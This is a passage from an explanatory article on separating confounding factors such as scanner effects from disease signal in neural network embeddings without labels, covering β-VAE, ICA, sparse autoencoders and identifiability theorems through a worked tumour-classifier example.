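# Separating confounding factors in neural networks without labels

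## What a confounder is and how unlabelled factors are separated

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an internal representation or embedding, and computes its answer from that list. For a microscope slide, the list reflects everything that shaped the image, including the tissue and any disease in it, as well as the stain, the machine that took the picture, and the laboratory that prepared the slide. Research on disentanglement looks for representations in which each coordinate, called a latent, responds to only one of these factors. Much of this research works without labels, so the method has no information about which factors exist or what values they take in a given image. Researchers hope that a user could then find the latent for an unwanted influence, see how much the network's answers depend on that influence, and remove it.

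### A tumour classifier and two scanners

In an invented example, a classifier learns to sort tissue slides into tumour and healthy from 2,000 slides supplied by two hospitals. A cancer centre supplied 1,000 of them, all from scanner A, and 800 show a tumour. A general hospital supplied the other 1,000, all from scanner B, and 200 show a tumour. Scanner A gives its images a slightly bluer tint, so in these data a bluer slide is four times as likely to show a tumour as any other slide, even though tumours do not cause the tint.

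The hospital affects how likely a slide is to contain a tumour, because doctors refer cancer patients to the cancer centre. It also determines the slide's tint, because each hospital owns one scanner. This makes the hospital a confounder, a variable that influences both a presumed cause (here the tumour) and an outcome (how the slide looks), so that the two are associated beyond any effect of one on the other. The hospital affects the pixels through its scanner, and most people would call the scanner itself the confounder. That shorthand is harmless as long as one remembers that the problem comes from the association between scanner and tumour.

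Without that tie, the scanner is only a nuisance factor, a source of variation that the user does not care about. If each hospital had sent 500 tumours and 500 healthy slides, the tint would still vary and the network would probably still encode it, but nobody could use it to predict cancer. Batch effects, the technical variation that samples share when a laboratory processes them together, are likewise only sometimes tied to the question under study.

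A shortcut, by contrast, is a property of the trained model. A classifier that labels every blue slide a tumour and every other slide healthy gets 80% of the training slides right (800 tumours from scanner A and 800 healthy slides from scanner B) without using any information about the cells. At a second general hospital that also uses scanner A, where 20% of slides show a tumour, it labels every slide a tumour and is right 20% of the time. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe getting the right answer for the wrong reason as a common cause of models that excel in training and fail in practice. The confounder made the shortcut available, but another network trained on the same slides might rely on the shape of the nuclei and not the tint, even if its representation clearly encodes the tint.

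The machine-learning literature often calls all three of these confounders. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, use "confounding features" to mean any irrelevant variations that do not reflect true biological differences, which is the definition of a nuisance factor. They also use "same-center confounders" for individual images from the same hospital that bias a classifier towards the wrong class, which is closer to a shortcut. *CHAMMI-75* (2025), a paper on pre-training with mixed microscopy images, calls batch signal a "confounding variable", while *Correcting Nuisance Variation using Wasserstein Distance* (2017) calls it "nuisance variation".

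The looseness matters when interpreting results. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen drew ten slides for each available pairing of five cancer types with five medical centres. Twenty of the 25 pairings existed, so this sampling removed much, but not all, of the association between centre and cancer type. A linear classifier still predicted the centre from the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the cancer type. This is strong evidence that the model encodes the centre, but whether the centre is a confounder depends on the data set somebody later trains on.

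### Why anyone wants to do this without labels

Labels would be enough if the make of the scanner were the only problem, because image files usually record it and there are established ways to use such records. The method in the 2017 Wasserstein paper, for example, requires the domain of each image, such as its laboratory or plate, and learns an adjustment that gives the embeddings for a given treatment the same distribution in every domain. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) uses training batches of 2,048 cell images, eight from each of 256 known perturbations, then tests how accurately a linear classifier can still identify the plate well each cell came from. Even with these labels, the paper warns that its training setup does not establish a causal separation of the two effects.

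Such methods correct only for factors that someone recorded. Few archives record the age of the scanner's lamp, which bottle of stain was used, or how thickly a technician cuts the tissue. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) say they work without supervision because researchers can almost never measure all the sources of batch variation in large cell-imaging screens. A label-free method might detect an influence that nobody thought to record.

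### Three ways to split a representation

The oldest of the three main families in deep learning builds the separation into training. An autoencoder has two halves, an encoder that compresses the input x into latents z and a decoder that rebuilds x from them. The variational autoencoder (VAE) puts noise in the middle: for each latent the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives the random draw z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, study a version with one extra dial, β:

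maximise  E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalizes the encoder when its output q(z|x) differs from a fixed prior p(z), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every latent. A latent that always outputs mean 0 and variance 1 incurs no penalty but carries no information about the input. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and a larger β increases the penalty for encoding information.

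Burgess and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why a latent should settle on one factor, which a penalty on information does not explain by itself. They suggest that the best code stores factors with different precision, because some improve the reconstruction more than others. Since the noise acts on each latent separately, the code can only do this by giving each factor its own latent. On images of a single blob that moved in two dimensions, their ordinary VAE spread the position over four latents, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. When they gradually increased the capacity of a model trained on simple shapes, it encoded position first, then size, shape and rotation. That model received the true factors as input, so the experiment illustrates the effect of limited capacity but not discovery without labels. By the same logic, a scanner's tint, which shifts every pixel, should be encoded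 early and a small cluster of tumour cells late, so a tight bottleneck might preserve the confounder and lose the disease.

What exactly does the penalty punish? Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split its average over the data into three parts:

average KL = I(z; n) + KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ) ) + Σ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

The first term is the information the latents hold about which training example n they came from. The second, the total correlation, is zero exactly when the latents are independent of one another, and the third keeps each latent close to its prior. Chen and colleagues credit the second term for the success of β-VAE, and their own variant, β-TCVAE, puts the extra weight on that term alone. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) similarly argues that one part of the penalty encourages independence and the other removes information about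 the image from the latents, which is why a high β gives blurry reconstructions.

Whitening followed by independent component analysis (ICA) needs no special training run, because it is applied to the embeddings of an already trained network. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) gives the underlying model as x = As, where the observed coordinates x are a linear mixture of hidden components s through an unknown matrix A. If the components are statistically independent and non-Gaussian, and A is square and invertible, then the data determine the components up to their order, sign and scale.

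The computation starts by subtracting the mean from the embeddings. Principal component analysis then finds the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, and dividing each by its standard deviation gives every direction a variance of 1. This is called whitening, and it leaves only a rotation to find. Whitening removes correlation but can leave other kinds of dependence, and Hyvärinen gives a small example. If the four points (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1) are equally likely, the two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because when the first is −1, the second must be 0.

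ICA looks for the missing rotation by way of non-Gaussianity. Sums of independent variables drift towards the bell curve, so a mixture generally looks more Gaussian than its ingredients, and the algorithm turns the axes until each looks as un-Gaussian as possible:

maximise  Σᵢ Σₜ G( wᵢ · z(t) ),  with the axes wᵢ at right angles

Here z(t) is the t-th whitened embedding, and G is often a smoothed version of −|u|, which favours axes on which most values are near zero and a few are far from it. If the components are Gaussian, the method cannot separate them, because whitened Gaussian data have the same distribution along every axis.

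Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, apply ICA to 300-dimensional word vectors. One resulting axis has "cars", "car" and "ferrari" near the top, another concerns Italian things, and "ferrari" has a large value on both. Nelson and colleagues run the same two steps on the embeddings of OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder (a network trained to fill in hidden patches of an image) for cell microscopy. The rotation improved a later classifier's performance on plates the classifier had not been trained on. Estimating the rotation took about an hour on 128 processor cores.

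The sparse autoencoder (SAE) also starts from a finished network, but it produces more coordinates than it receives. The motive is the superposition hypothesis, which Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024), in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, set out as follows. A representation x of dimension d is a weighted sum of concept directions, x ≈ Σ zₘWₘ. The stock of available concepts is far larger than d, and any one input uses only a few of them. A single neuron then takes part in many concepts, and inspecting it alone tells little. The SAE's encoder computes the long list z from x, its decoder multiplies z by the directions W to give a reconstruction x̂, and training in the common form aims to

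minimise  ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zₘ|

The first term is reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so a latent stays on only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Donhauser and colleagues, who work on cell microscopy, compare their own algorithm with a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest latents for each input. TopK had a common problem in that 7,640 of its 8,192 latents were "dead", meaning that they almost never switched on. Their algorithm, which left 55 dead, replaces the encoder with a search that picks the directions closest to x, subtracts their contribution and searches again on what remains. Some of the latents it found corresponded to light leaks and dead cells, and others to biological patterns, so technical faults can get their own latents.

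### The trouble with assuming independence

Each family replaces labels with an assumption about what factors are like, and an impossibility theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary. The β-VAE and ICA assume that factors are independent, which confounded factors violate because they are correlated. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat confounders as common causes of the factors behind the data. They count factors as disentangled if, given those common causes, forcing a change in one leaves the others unchanged. Tumour and scanner pass that test, since rescanning a slide on the other machine doesn't change the tissue, but they are still correlated because both depend on the hospital.

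Tumour status and scanner have a correlation of 0.6 in the 2,000 slides. Whitened coordinates are uncorrelated by construction, so no rotation of them can produce one axis that equals tumour status and another that equals the scanner. At least one axis has to mix the two. The total-correlation penalty has the same problem, because two latents that matched the factors exactly would share about 0.28 bits of information, which the objective would penalise. The independence assumption therefore fails when the factors are correlated, which is when a user most needs to separate them.

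How much this hurts in practice is an empirical question. Hyvärinen remarks that ICA often estimates the components quite well even when they are far from independent. A modest correlation may shift the estimated directions only a little. The sparse autoencoder does not require independence, but it favours latents that are rarely active, so it suits a light leak, which is rare, better than the tint of scanner A, which is present on every second slide.

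### Splitting, finding and measuring

Suppose the separation has worked, and one of 300 axes now tracks only the scanner. We still don't know which one, because ICA returns its axes unnamed and in arbitrary order. Marconato and colleagues argue that disentanglement alone is not enough to make a model's latents match the concepts a person has in mind. People usually interpret an axis by looking at the inputs that score highest on it, but this can mislead them when the data is confounded. The 20 highest-scoring slides on the scanner axis would all come from scanner A, but about 16 of them would also show a tumour, so a pathologist who looked through them could reasonably label the axis "tumour".

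Measuring how much the scanner contributes to the output is a further task. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, describe the standard approach of altering a feature and observing how the prediction changes. One version shuffles the feature's values across samples and records the drop in performance. Shuffling the scanner latent of the classifier that takes blue for tumour would cut its accuracy from 80% to 50%. A classifier that ignored the tint would lose no accuracy, even if its representation encoded the tint clearly. Munroe and colleagues caution that altered inputs no longer belong to the training distribution, so some of the change may come from the inputs being unusual, and the same applies to altered latents. A bad split also distorts the measurement. If the "scanner" latent is partly a tumour latent, shuffling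 it removes real evidence of tumour, and the resulting loss of accuracy is wrongly attributed to the scanner.

High decoding accuracy, like the 99.3% for Phikon-v2, therefore shows how much the model encodes but not how much of it the model uses. De Jong and colleagues began to address use by taking slides that a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong and checking which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre played no part, one in five of these neighbours would come from the slide's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

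### Where labels enter

They needed to know each slide's centre to find that out, and most work that goes under the name "unsupervised" uses labels somewhere. There are four places to look:

1. Training. Donhauser and colleagues whiten with unperturbed control cells, to play down variation that every experiment contains, and they call this weak supervision themselves, since somebody has to know which cells were the controls. Learning the axes from healthy slides alone would be the equivalent for the tumour classifier.
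2. Choosing among trained models. On synthetic images, Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders with several settings of one regulariser and selected among them with the help of the true factors, following earlier practice, to show best-case performance. Donhauser and colleagues chose which layer of the network to study by how well a labelled probe performed on it.
3. Naming latents. Yamagiwa and colleagues name an axis after its top word. With images, a researcher might ask an expert, or correlate each latent with the scanner log.
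4. Evaluation. The score that Chen and colleagues propose takes each known factor, finds the latent that shares the most information with it, and subtracts the share of the runner-up. It cannot be computed unless the factors are known.

These uses of labels are not equally serious. The researcher uses evaluation labels only to check whether the method worked. Labels used to select a training run do help the method, because separation can vary a good deal between runs, and a user without labels can't pick out the good run this way. Using labels to name the latents is a problem because the argument for label-free methods is that they can handle variation nobody recorded. If a lamp faded over two years and nobody logged it, the user has nothing to correlate the latents with. Even if the method isolated the lamp's effect perfectly, the user would have to recognise the latent by eye or guess its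 cause.

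## Mathematical results on what unlabelled data can determine

Suppose every slide depends on t, the amount of tumour in the tissue, and s, the strength of the scanner's tint. A method given unlimited slides but no values of t or s generally can't recover them, because other pairs of latent variables would produce exactly the same slides. Recovery requires extra assumptions about how the factors are distributed or how they act on the image, and some of these assumptions are hard to defend for a confounder.

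### The rotation problem

Say that t and s are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new latents:

a = (t + s)/√2,  b = (t − s)/√2

Both a and b have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because a and b are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so together they have the same distribution as t and s. A decoder for a and b can turn the axes back and then draw the same slide as before. The two models therefore assign the same probability to every possible slide, and no amount of unlabelled data could favour one over the other. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem in multivariate statistics.

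The two models are very different for the user. A slide with a lot of tumour and an average tint (t = 2, s = 0) has a = b = 1.41. Suppose the user takes b for the scanner latent, sets it to zero and decodes the result. Turning the axes back gives t = 1 and s = 1, so the "cleaned" slide has lost half its tumour and its tint is no longer average.

The problem is not confined to Gaussians. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the following. Take two or more independent latents z with a density p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z (formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j). The proof builds such a function in four steps:

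1. Replace each latent by its rank, meaning the share of the population that lies below it. Ranks are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank to the value with that rank in a standard Gaussian distribution. The latents are now independent standard Gaussians.
3. Rotate or reflect them with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. They remain independent standard Gaussians, but each one now mixes all the originals.
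4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distributions.

If tumour and tint are both uniform between 0 and 1, step 2 maps a slide with tumour 0.9 and tint 0.5 to (1.28, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives (0.91, 0.91), and mapping back gives (0.82, 0.82). If the tumour value drops to 0.5 and the tint stays at 0.5, both new latents drop to 0.5. The new latents are uniform and independent, like the originals, but both change with the tumour value.

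Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others. The model needs a bias to settle on one solution, and that solution is right only if the data has a matching structure. They leave open the possibility that disentanglement works in practice, since real images may well have such structure, and they tested this separately on more than 12,000 trained models. The theorem covers only independent latents, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

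An older and simpler construction shows how little independence guarantees on its own. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; journal version 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. The construction works for any two measured variables, such as the blueness of a slide and the density of its cell nuclei. In the confounded slides from two hospitals, these would probably be correlated, because the blue slides contain most of the tumours. Replacing the density with its rank among equally blue slides gives a variable that is uniformly distributed whatever the blueness, and so is independent of it. A method that looks only for independence must accept blueness and this rank as a solution. It must equally accept density and the rank of blueness among slides of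 equal density. Strongly confounded data can therefore yield perfectly independent latents that are not the factors anyone wants.

### What non-Gaussian factors add

If the mixing is linear, the shape of the distributions can give the rotation away. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are compared with a Gaussian, for which it is 0. For a uniform variable it is −1.2. When t and s are independent, uniform and of unit variance, an axis at angle θ to the tumour axis has

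excess kurtosis = −1.2 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The excess kurtosis is −1.2 on the true axes, t and s, −0.9 after a turn of 22.5 degrees and −0.6 after 45 degrees. An ICA algorithm that turns the axes until the excess kurtosis is as far from zero as possible therefore stops at t and s. With Gaussian factors the excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so the algorithm cannot tell which axes are the true ones.

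A direct check also shows that the rotated uniform latents are not independent. With unit variance, t and s each range from −1.73 to 1.73. The latent a reaches its maximum of 2.45 only when both t and s are at their maximum, and then b must be 0.

This is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which also holds for uniform factors, because their function transforms the space nonlinearly before and after rotating it, whereas linear ICA considers only linear mixtures. An image is not a linear mixture of its factors, so anyone who wants to apply linear ICA to a network's representation needs a separate reason to rule out such nonlinear transformations.

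### Near-identifiability

Nelson and colleagues supply one, based on distances. They start by separating two properties that other work often runs together. Let f and f′ be encoders from any two training runs that both reach the lowest possible expected loss. The representation is statistically ε-nearly identifiable if some simple transformation h satisfies

‖ f(x) − h(f′(x)) ‖ ≤ ε  for almost every input x

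It is structurally ε-nearly identifiable if the same kind of statement holds with the true factors u(x) in place of the second run:

‖ h(f(x)) − u(x) ‖ ≤ ε  for almost every input x

How much these results guarantee depends on which transformations count as simple. Nelson and colleagues consider all invertible linear maps, then rigid motions (rotations, reflections and shifts), then signed permutations, which only reorder the latents and flip their signs. Someone looking for a scanner latent needs agreement up to signed permutations, because a rotation can turn tumour and scanner into a and b.

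Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, since two runs that are both close to the truth are also close to each other. The reverse does not hold. If every run returned a and b, the runs would agree perfectly, but none would have recovered the true factors.

Theorem 1 concerns agreement between runs. Take two trained autoencoders that give the same outputs, and match each point in one latent space with the point in the other that decodes to the same output. This gives a map from one latent space to the other. Now assume that each decoder is locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L, which means that a short step in latent space changes the output by between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L times the length of the step. The map between the latent spaces then changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². By an existing result in geometry, a map that nearly preserves distances has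 to lie near a rigid motion, so the two representations agree up to a rigid motion within

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the latent space and c depends only on the number of latents. The proof also requires a smooth decoder that never gives the same output for two different latent points, and representations that fill a convex region. It doesn't require the autoencoder to reconstruct its inputs perfectly, only that different runs arrive at the same outputs.

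The bound is very loose. With three latents, c is about 18.8, so a decoder that stretches distances by at most 1% gives an ε of 2.7 times the diameter. This is no constraint, because placing the two latent spaces on top of each other would do better. The bound falls below one diameter only when distortion is below about 0.14%. Real networks agree far more closely than the bound requires, so the theorem is better read as a reason why runs might agree than as a prediction of how closely they do.

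Theorem 2 deals with the remaining rotation. If two runs agree up to a linear map within ε, then after whitening and ICA they agree up to a signed permutation, within

ε′ = Kε + K′ε²

The constants K and K′ grow as the peak of ICA's objective becomes flatter. In the kurtosis example, uniform factors give a clear optimum, but nearly Gaussian factors give an almost flat curve, so a small difference between two runs can rotate the axes a long way. Nelson and colleagues therefore assume a sharp optimum, unique up to order and sign, but not that the components ICA finds are truly independent. Omitting the independence assumption makes the result more general, but ICA could then return the same mixture of tumour and scanner after every training run.

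Only Theorem 3 connects the latents to the real factors. Its proof is the same as before, except that the process that generated the images replaces one of the two networks. The result depends mainly on three assumptions.

**Independent, non-Gaussian factors.** ICA needs these to find the right rotation, for the reasons given above.

One theorem requires the process that turns factors into images to be smooth, one-to-one and locally bi-Lipschitz with a constant close to 1, so that it roughly preserves distances. In the uniform version of the construction by Locatello and colleagues, the bending makes a small change in tumour near the top of its range (at 0.999, with the tint at 0.5) move the new latents about eleven times as far as the same change in the middle. If the true process roughly preserves distances, a model built on those latents can't, so the theorem excludes it.

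Nelson and colleagues show that some simple image processes qualify. When a white square moves sideways across a black background, each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so equal steps in position give equal steps in image space. If the square's size also varies, a step changes more pixels for a big square than for a small one. When the largest square is four times the size of the smallest, the same step moves the image twice as far in image space for the largest as for the smallest.

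Scanners could easily cause this sort of distortion. If scanner B records images at half the contrast of scanner A, any difference between two pieces of tissue is half as large on scanner B. Changing the units used to measure tumour would not help, because the factor of two depends on the scanner. Even with the best overall scaling, the formula for three latents gives an ε of 18.8 diameters before adding the error from ICA.

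The theorem assumes **perfect reconstruction**, meaning that the autoencoder reproduces every image exactly. The autoencoder must also be flexible enough to represent the true process. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an autoencoder that drops a faint factor to save space, or a masked autoencoder, which can't always fill in the hidden patches correctly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their theory does not cover the structural side of the masked case. OpenPhenom, the cell-microscopy model to which they apply ICA, is a masked autoencoder, so the theorem motivates that experiment but doesn't guarantee its results.

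They say the main limitation of their work is that the distance condition is hard to test. For small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, they estimated how much the decoder distorts distances by taking small steps in latent space and measuring the change in the output. They also argue that common training techniques, such as weight decay, push networks towards preserving distances. But the condition in Theorem 3 also applies to the process that produced the images. For real slides, nobody can vary the true factors in small steps and measure the result, because the true factors are what the method is supposed to find.

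### Independence and confounding

The distance condition may or may not hold for a given set of images, but a confounder violates the independence assumption almost by definition. In their description of the microscopy setting, Nelson and colleagues assume biological factors and "independent technical variates", so the technical variation is a nuisance factor in the sense used here, not a confounder.

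Careful study design can make the assumption true. A laboratory could randomly assign slides to scanners or treatments to plates. The analysis would then need no labels, though somebody must have controlled the experiment. But randomisation also stops the scanner from being a confounder, so Theorem 3 can support removing leftover technical noise from a well-designed screen, but not separating tumour from scanner in an archive where the two are correlated. Even designed experiments may not fully satisfy the assumption. In the data that Nelson and colleagues used to test OpenPhenom, some plates contained only untreated control cells, so plate and treatment were not fully independent.

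It is possible to work out how much damage a correlation does. Give t and s unit variance and a correlation of 0.6, as in the slides from the two hospitals. Whitened axes have to be uncorrelated, and the pair that treats both factors alike is

tumour axis = 1.19 t − 0.40 s
scanner axis = 1.19 s − 0.40 t

A change in the tumour alone moves the "scanner" axis a third as far as an equal change in the scanner does. Other rotations shift the error between the axes without removing it. For example, if one axis is exactly t, the other must be 1.25 s − 0.75 t. The rotation ICA returns depends on the shapes of the distributions. With a correlation of 0.1, the contamination when the error is split evenly between the axes falls from a third to about a twentieth, so a slight imbalance left by imperfect randomisation shouldn't matter much.

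### Assumptions about how factors act on the image

Another approach replaces the assumption about how the factors are distributed with one about their effects. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) does this for networks that are already trained. In one of its examples, an image classifier mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures had dark backgrounds, and the classifier had learned the association. Explaining such an error requires splitting the network's embedding into concepts like darkness and shape, which are often correlated.

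Both criteria use the Jacobian of the generating process, a table with one row per pixel and one column per factor. Each entry measures how much that pixel changes when that factor changes slightly.

- Disjoint mechanisms: no pixel responds to more than one factor at a time. The columns have their non-zero entries in different rows, although the affected regions may move from image to image.
- Independent mechanisms: the columns are orthogonal. Two factors may affect the same pixels, but the products of their effects have to sum to zero over the image.

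The generating process is unknown, so Leemann and colleagues work with the encoder. They assume that the embedding e is a linear mixture of the true factors, e = Dz with D invertible, and that the encoder's output is unaffected by any change in the image that the factors could not have caused. They search for a matrix M that makes the gradients of the new latents Me disjoint or orthogonal. Under these assumptions, if the gradients are disjoint, Me equals the true factors up to order and scale. This holds for any distribution of the factors, even if they are correlated, Gaussian or both.

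Orthogonality alone is not enough, because a rotation can again mix two factors while keeping their columns orthogonal. Let p and q be the orthogonal columns for two factors. The dot product of the mixed columns p + q and p − q is |p|² − |q|², which is zero if p and q have the same length. If p is twice as long as q on another image, with |q| = 1, the dot product there is 4 − 1 = 3, so the mixed columns are not orthogonal. Leemann and colleagues therefore require the relative strength of the factors to differ between at least two images.

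They checked the theory on artificial images for which they could compute every derivative. One set showed three bars that changed shade and a fourth that moved up and down. The effects were disjoint but always equally strong. As predicted, the disjointness criterion recovered the factors perfectly and the orthogonality criterion failed. The other set showed a single bar that varied in colour, width and position. Its effects overlapped but were orthogonal, and the results were reversed.

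Leemann and colleagues next tested encoders trained on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with six known factors, which they resampled so that two factors were correlated. They tested four kinds of VAE with each of three correlated pairs. The search for concepts used no labels. They used the known factors only to create the correlations and score the results. The score, DCI, is 1 when each latent predicts exactly one factor and each factor needs only one latent. The disjointness criterion did best in 11 of the 12 combinations. With floor and background colour correlated, it raised the score of a β-VAE from 0.497 to 0.641, while ICA raised it to 0.574. ICA's results were erratic, and for the same pair it lowered the score of FactorVAE, another variant, from 0.507 to 0.294.

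A further test used Gaussian factors and varied the correlation. The scores of the β-VAE and of ICA began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5. Both new criteria scored higher than the β-VAE up to a correlation of about 0.85, but not beyond that. Leemann and colleagues suspect that the β-VAE had by then merged the two factors into one, in which case no method that works on the finished embedding could have separated them.

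They also trained a classifier on Shapes3D, using class labels derived from four of the factors, and applied each method to the classifier's six-dimensional embedding. The table gives the DCI scores. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the difference between the two correlated factors, so a smaller spread means a stronger correlation.

| Axes | No correlation | Spread 0.2 | Spread 0.15 | Spread 0.1 |
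|---|---|---|---|---|
| The embedding's own | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| Principal components | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| Orthogonal mechanisms | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

ICA is far better when the factors are uncorrelated, but correlation lowers its score by 37% to 53%. The disjointness criterion then scores highest, though only slightly above principal components at two of the three settings, and no score under correlation is close to 1. Leemann and colleagues attribute the improvement at the strongest correlation to the two correlated factors beginning to act as one, which makes the problem easier but doesn't help anyone trying to separate a confounder. They recommend ICA when there is evidence that the factors are independent, but a user worried about unrecorded confounders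 will rarely have such evidence.

The bird photographs had no true factors to score against, so Leemann and colleagues extracted 30 concepts from a 512-dimensional embedding and compared them with human annotations. One concept ranged from black birds to white ones. The concepts from the disjointness criterion generally matched the annotations more closely than those from ICA. The researchers used labels at this stage to match concepts to attributes. They acknowledge that most real images will not strictly meet their conditions.

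The effects of tumour and scanner are not disjoint, because a tint changes every pixel, including those that show the tumour. They might be orthogonal if a tumour darkened some pixels and lightened others in the right balance. But tumours often have many densely packed nuclei, which the usual stain colours blue-purple, so more tumour would tend to make a slide bluer, as scanner A does. The two columns would then point partly in the same direction, and an orthogonality criterion would separate them incorrectly.

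More recent theory has relaxed the requirement that the embedding be a linear mixture. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, treat general smooth, invertible generating processes with orthogonal effects. They argue that orthogonal effects are what make concepts separate, and they give hair length and gender as an example of concepts that are distinct but statistically dependent. To identify dependent factors, they assume a technical condition on how the factors interact and that every combination of factor values is possible.

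The example of a ball on a rectangular field shows why every value of one factor must be able to occur with every value of the other. We can describe the ball's position by how far it is along the field's length and width, or by its distance and angle from the centre. In both systems, changing one coordinate moves the ball at right angles to the direction in which changing the other moves it. Every length can occur with every width, but far from the centre only some angles keep the ball on the field. The condition therefore rules out distance and angle and leaves length and width.

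Correlation does not violate this condition as long as no combination is missing. The theorem concerns continuous factors, so it applies to two makes of scanner only by analogy. The invented archive has 200 tumour slides from scanner B and 200 healthy slides from scanner A, so all four combinations occur despite the correlation of 0.6. In the pathology data of de Jong and colleagues, by contrast, 5 of the 25 pairings of cancer type and medical centre were missing.

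Simon and colleagues' result seems best described as an instance of what Locatello and colleagues asked for, since orthogonality is an explicit inductive bias about both the model and the data. Simon and colleagues instead present it as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. If the real factors have overlapping effects, the method may still return a well-defined set of latents, but these will not correspond to the tumour and the scanner. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) offers a wider choice of conditions on how factors act, some based on sparsity, and its results hold however strongly the factors depend on each other. However, these results identify subspaces rather than individual latents, so the latents within a group may remain mixed.

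### Identification with recorded information

Recorded information about each image can serve the same purpose as the assumptions about effects described above. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proved in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020) that a VAE can recover its latents up to very simple transformations if its prior depends on an additional observed variable, such as a class label. The latents must be independent given this auxiliary variable, but they may be correlated overall. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists the remaining requirements of this line of work: the auxiliary variable must change the distribution of the latents sufficiently, the prior must belong to the exponential family (a broad class that includes the Gaussian), and the decoder must map different latent points to different outputs.

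The Gaussian example shows why an auxiliary variable helps. Suppose t and s both have variance 1 in one group of slides, but t has variance 4 in a second group. The rotated latents a and b are still independent in the first group. In the second, each has variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Only t and s (up to order, sign and scale) are independent in both groups, so the rotation can be identified with the group labels but not from the pooled data. If both variances had risen to 4, the labels would not have helped.

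Independence given an auxiliary variable suits confounding much better than plain independence. Tumour and scanner are correlated across the archive but not within a single hospital. However, the method requires a record of the hospital during training, so Khemakhem and colleagues' result is not label-free in the sense that matters for an unrecorded confounder. Nelson and colleagues add that the result primarily concerns agreement between runs, and that it extends to the true factors only if the real data-generating process has the same form as the model.

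Image files usually contain the make of the scanner, which makes it a convenient auxiliary variable, but it also helps determine the pixels. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) reports that existing methods do not account for an auxiliary variable that is itself part of the mixture. Information about the variable then leaks into the estimated latents. The usual score, which correlates each estimated latent with a true one, can miss this leak because a latent may correlate well with its own factor and still contain information about the scanner.

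However, the auxiliary variable need not be the confounder itself, and Khemakhem and colleagues allow almost any other observation. If a scanner lamp faded over two years without anyone noticing, the date on the image file might serve as the auxiliary variable, provided that the tint and the tissue were independent among slides from the same week and that their distributions changed sufficiently from week to week.

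## Tests on synthetic data with known factors

Theorems about label-free methods rely on assumptions that real images satisfy only roughly at best. To find out how well the methods work in practice, researchers test them on synthetic images whose factors they chose. Because they know the true value of every factor in each image, they can check whether a latent varies with one factor or several.

### Images made from known factors

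The same few data sets recur throughout this work. dSprites contains flat white shapes that vary in form, size, rotation and position. Shapes3D shows a single object in a room with coloured walls. Falcor3D and Isaac3D contain more elaborate rendered scenes, of a living room in Falcor3D and a kitchen in Isaac3D. Isaac3D has nine factors, including the camera's height and the strength and direction of the light. MPI3D consists of photographs of a real robot arm.

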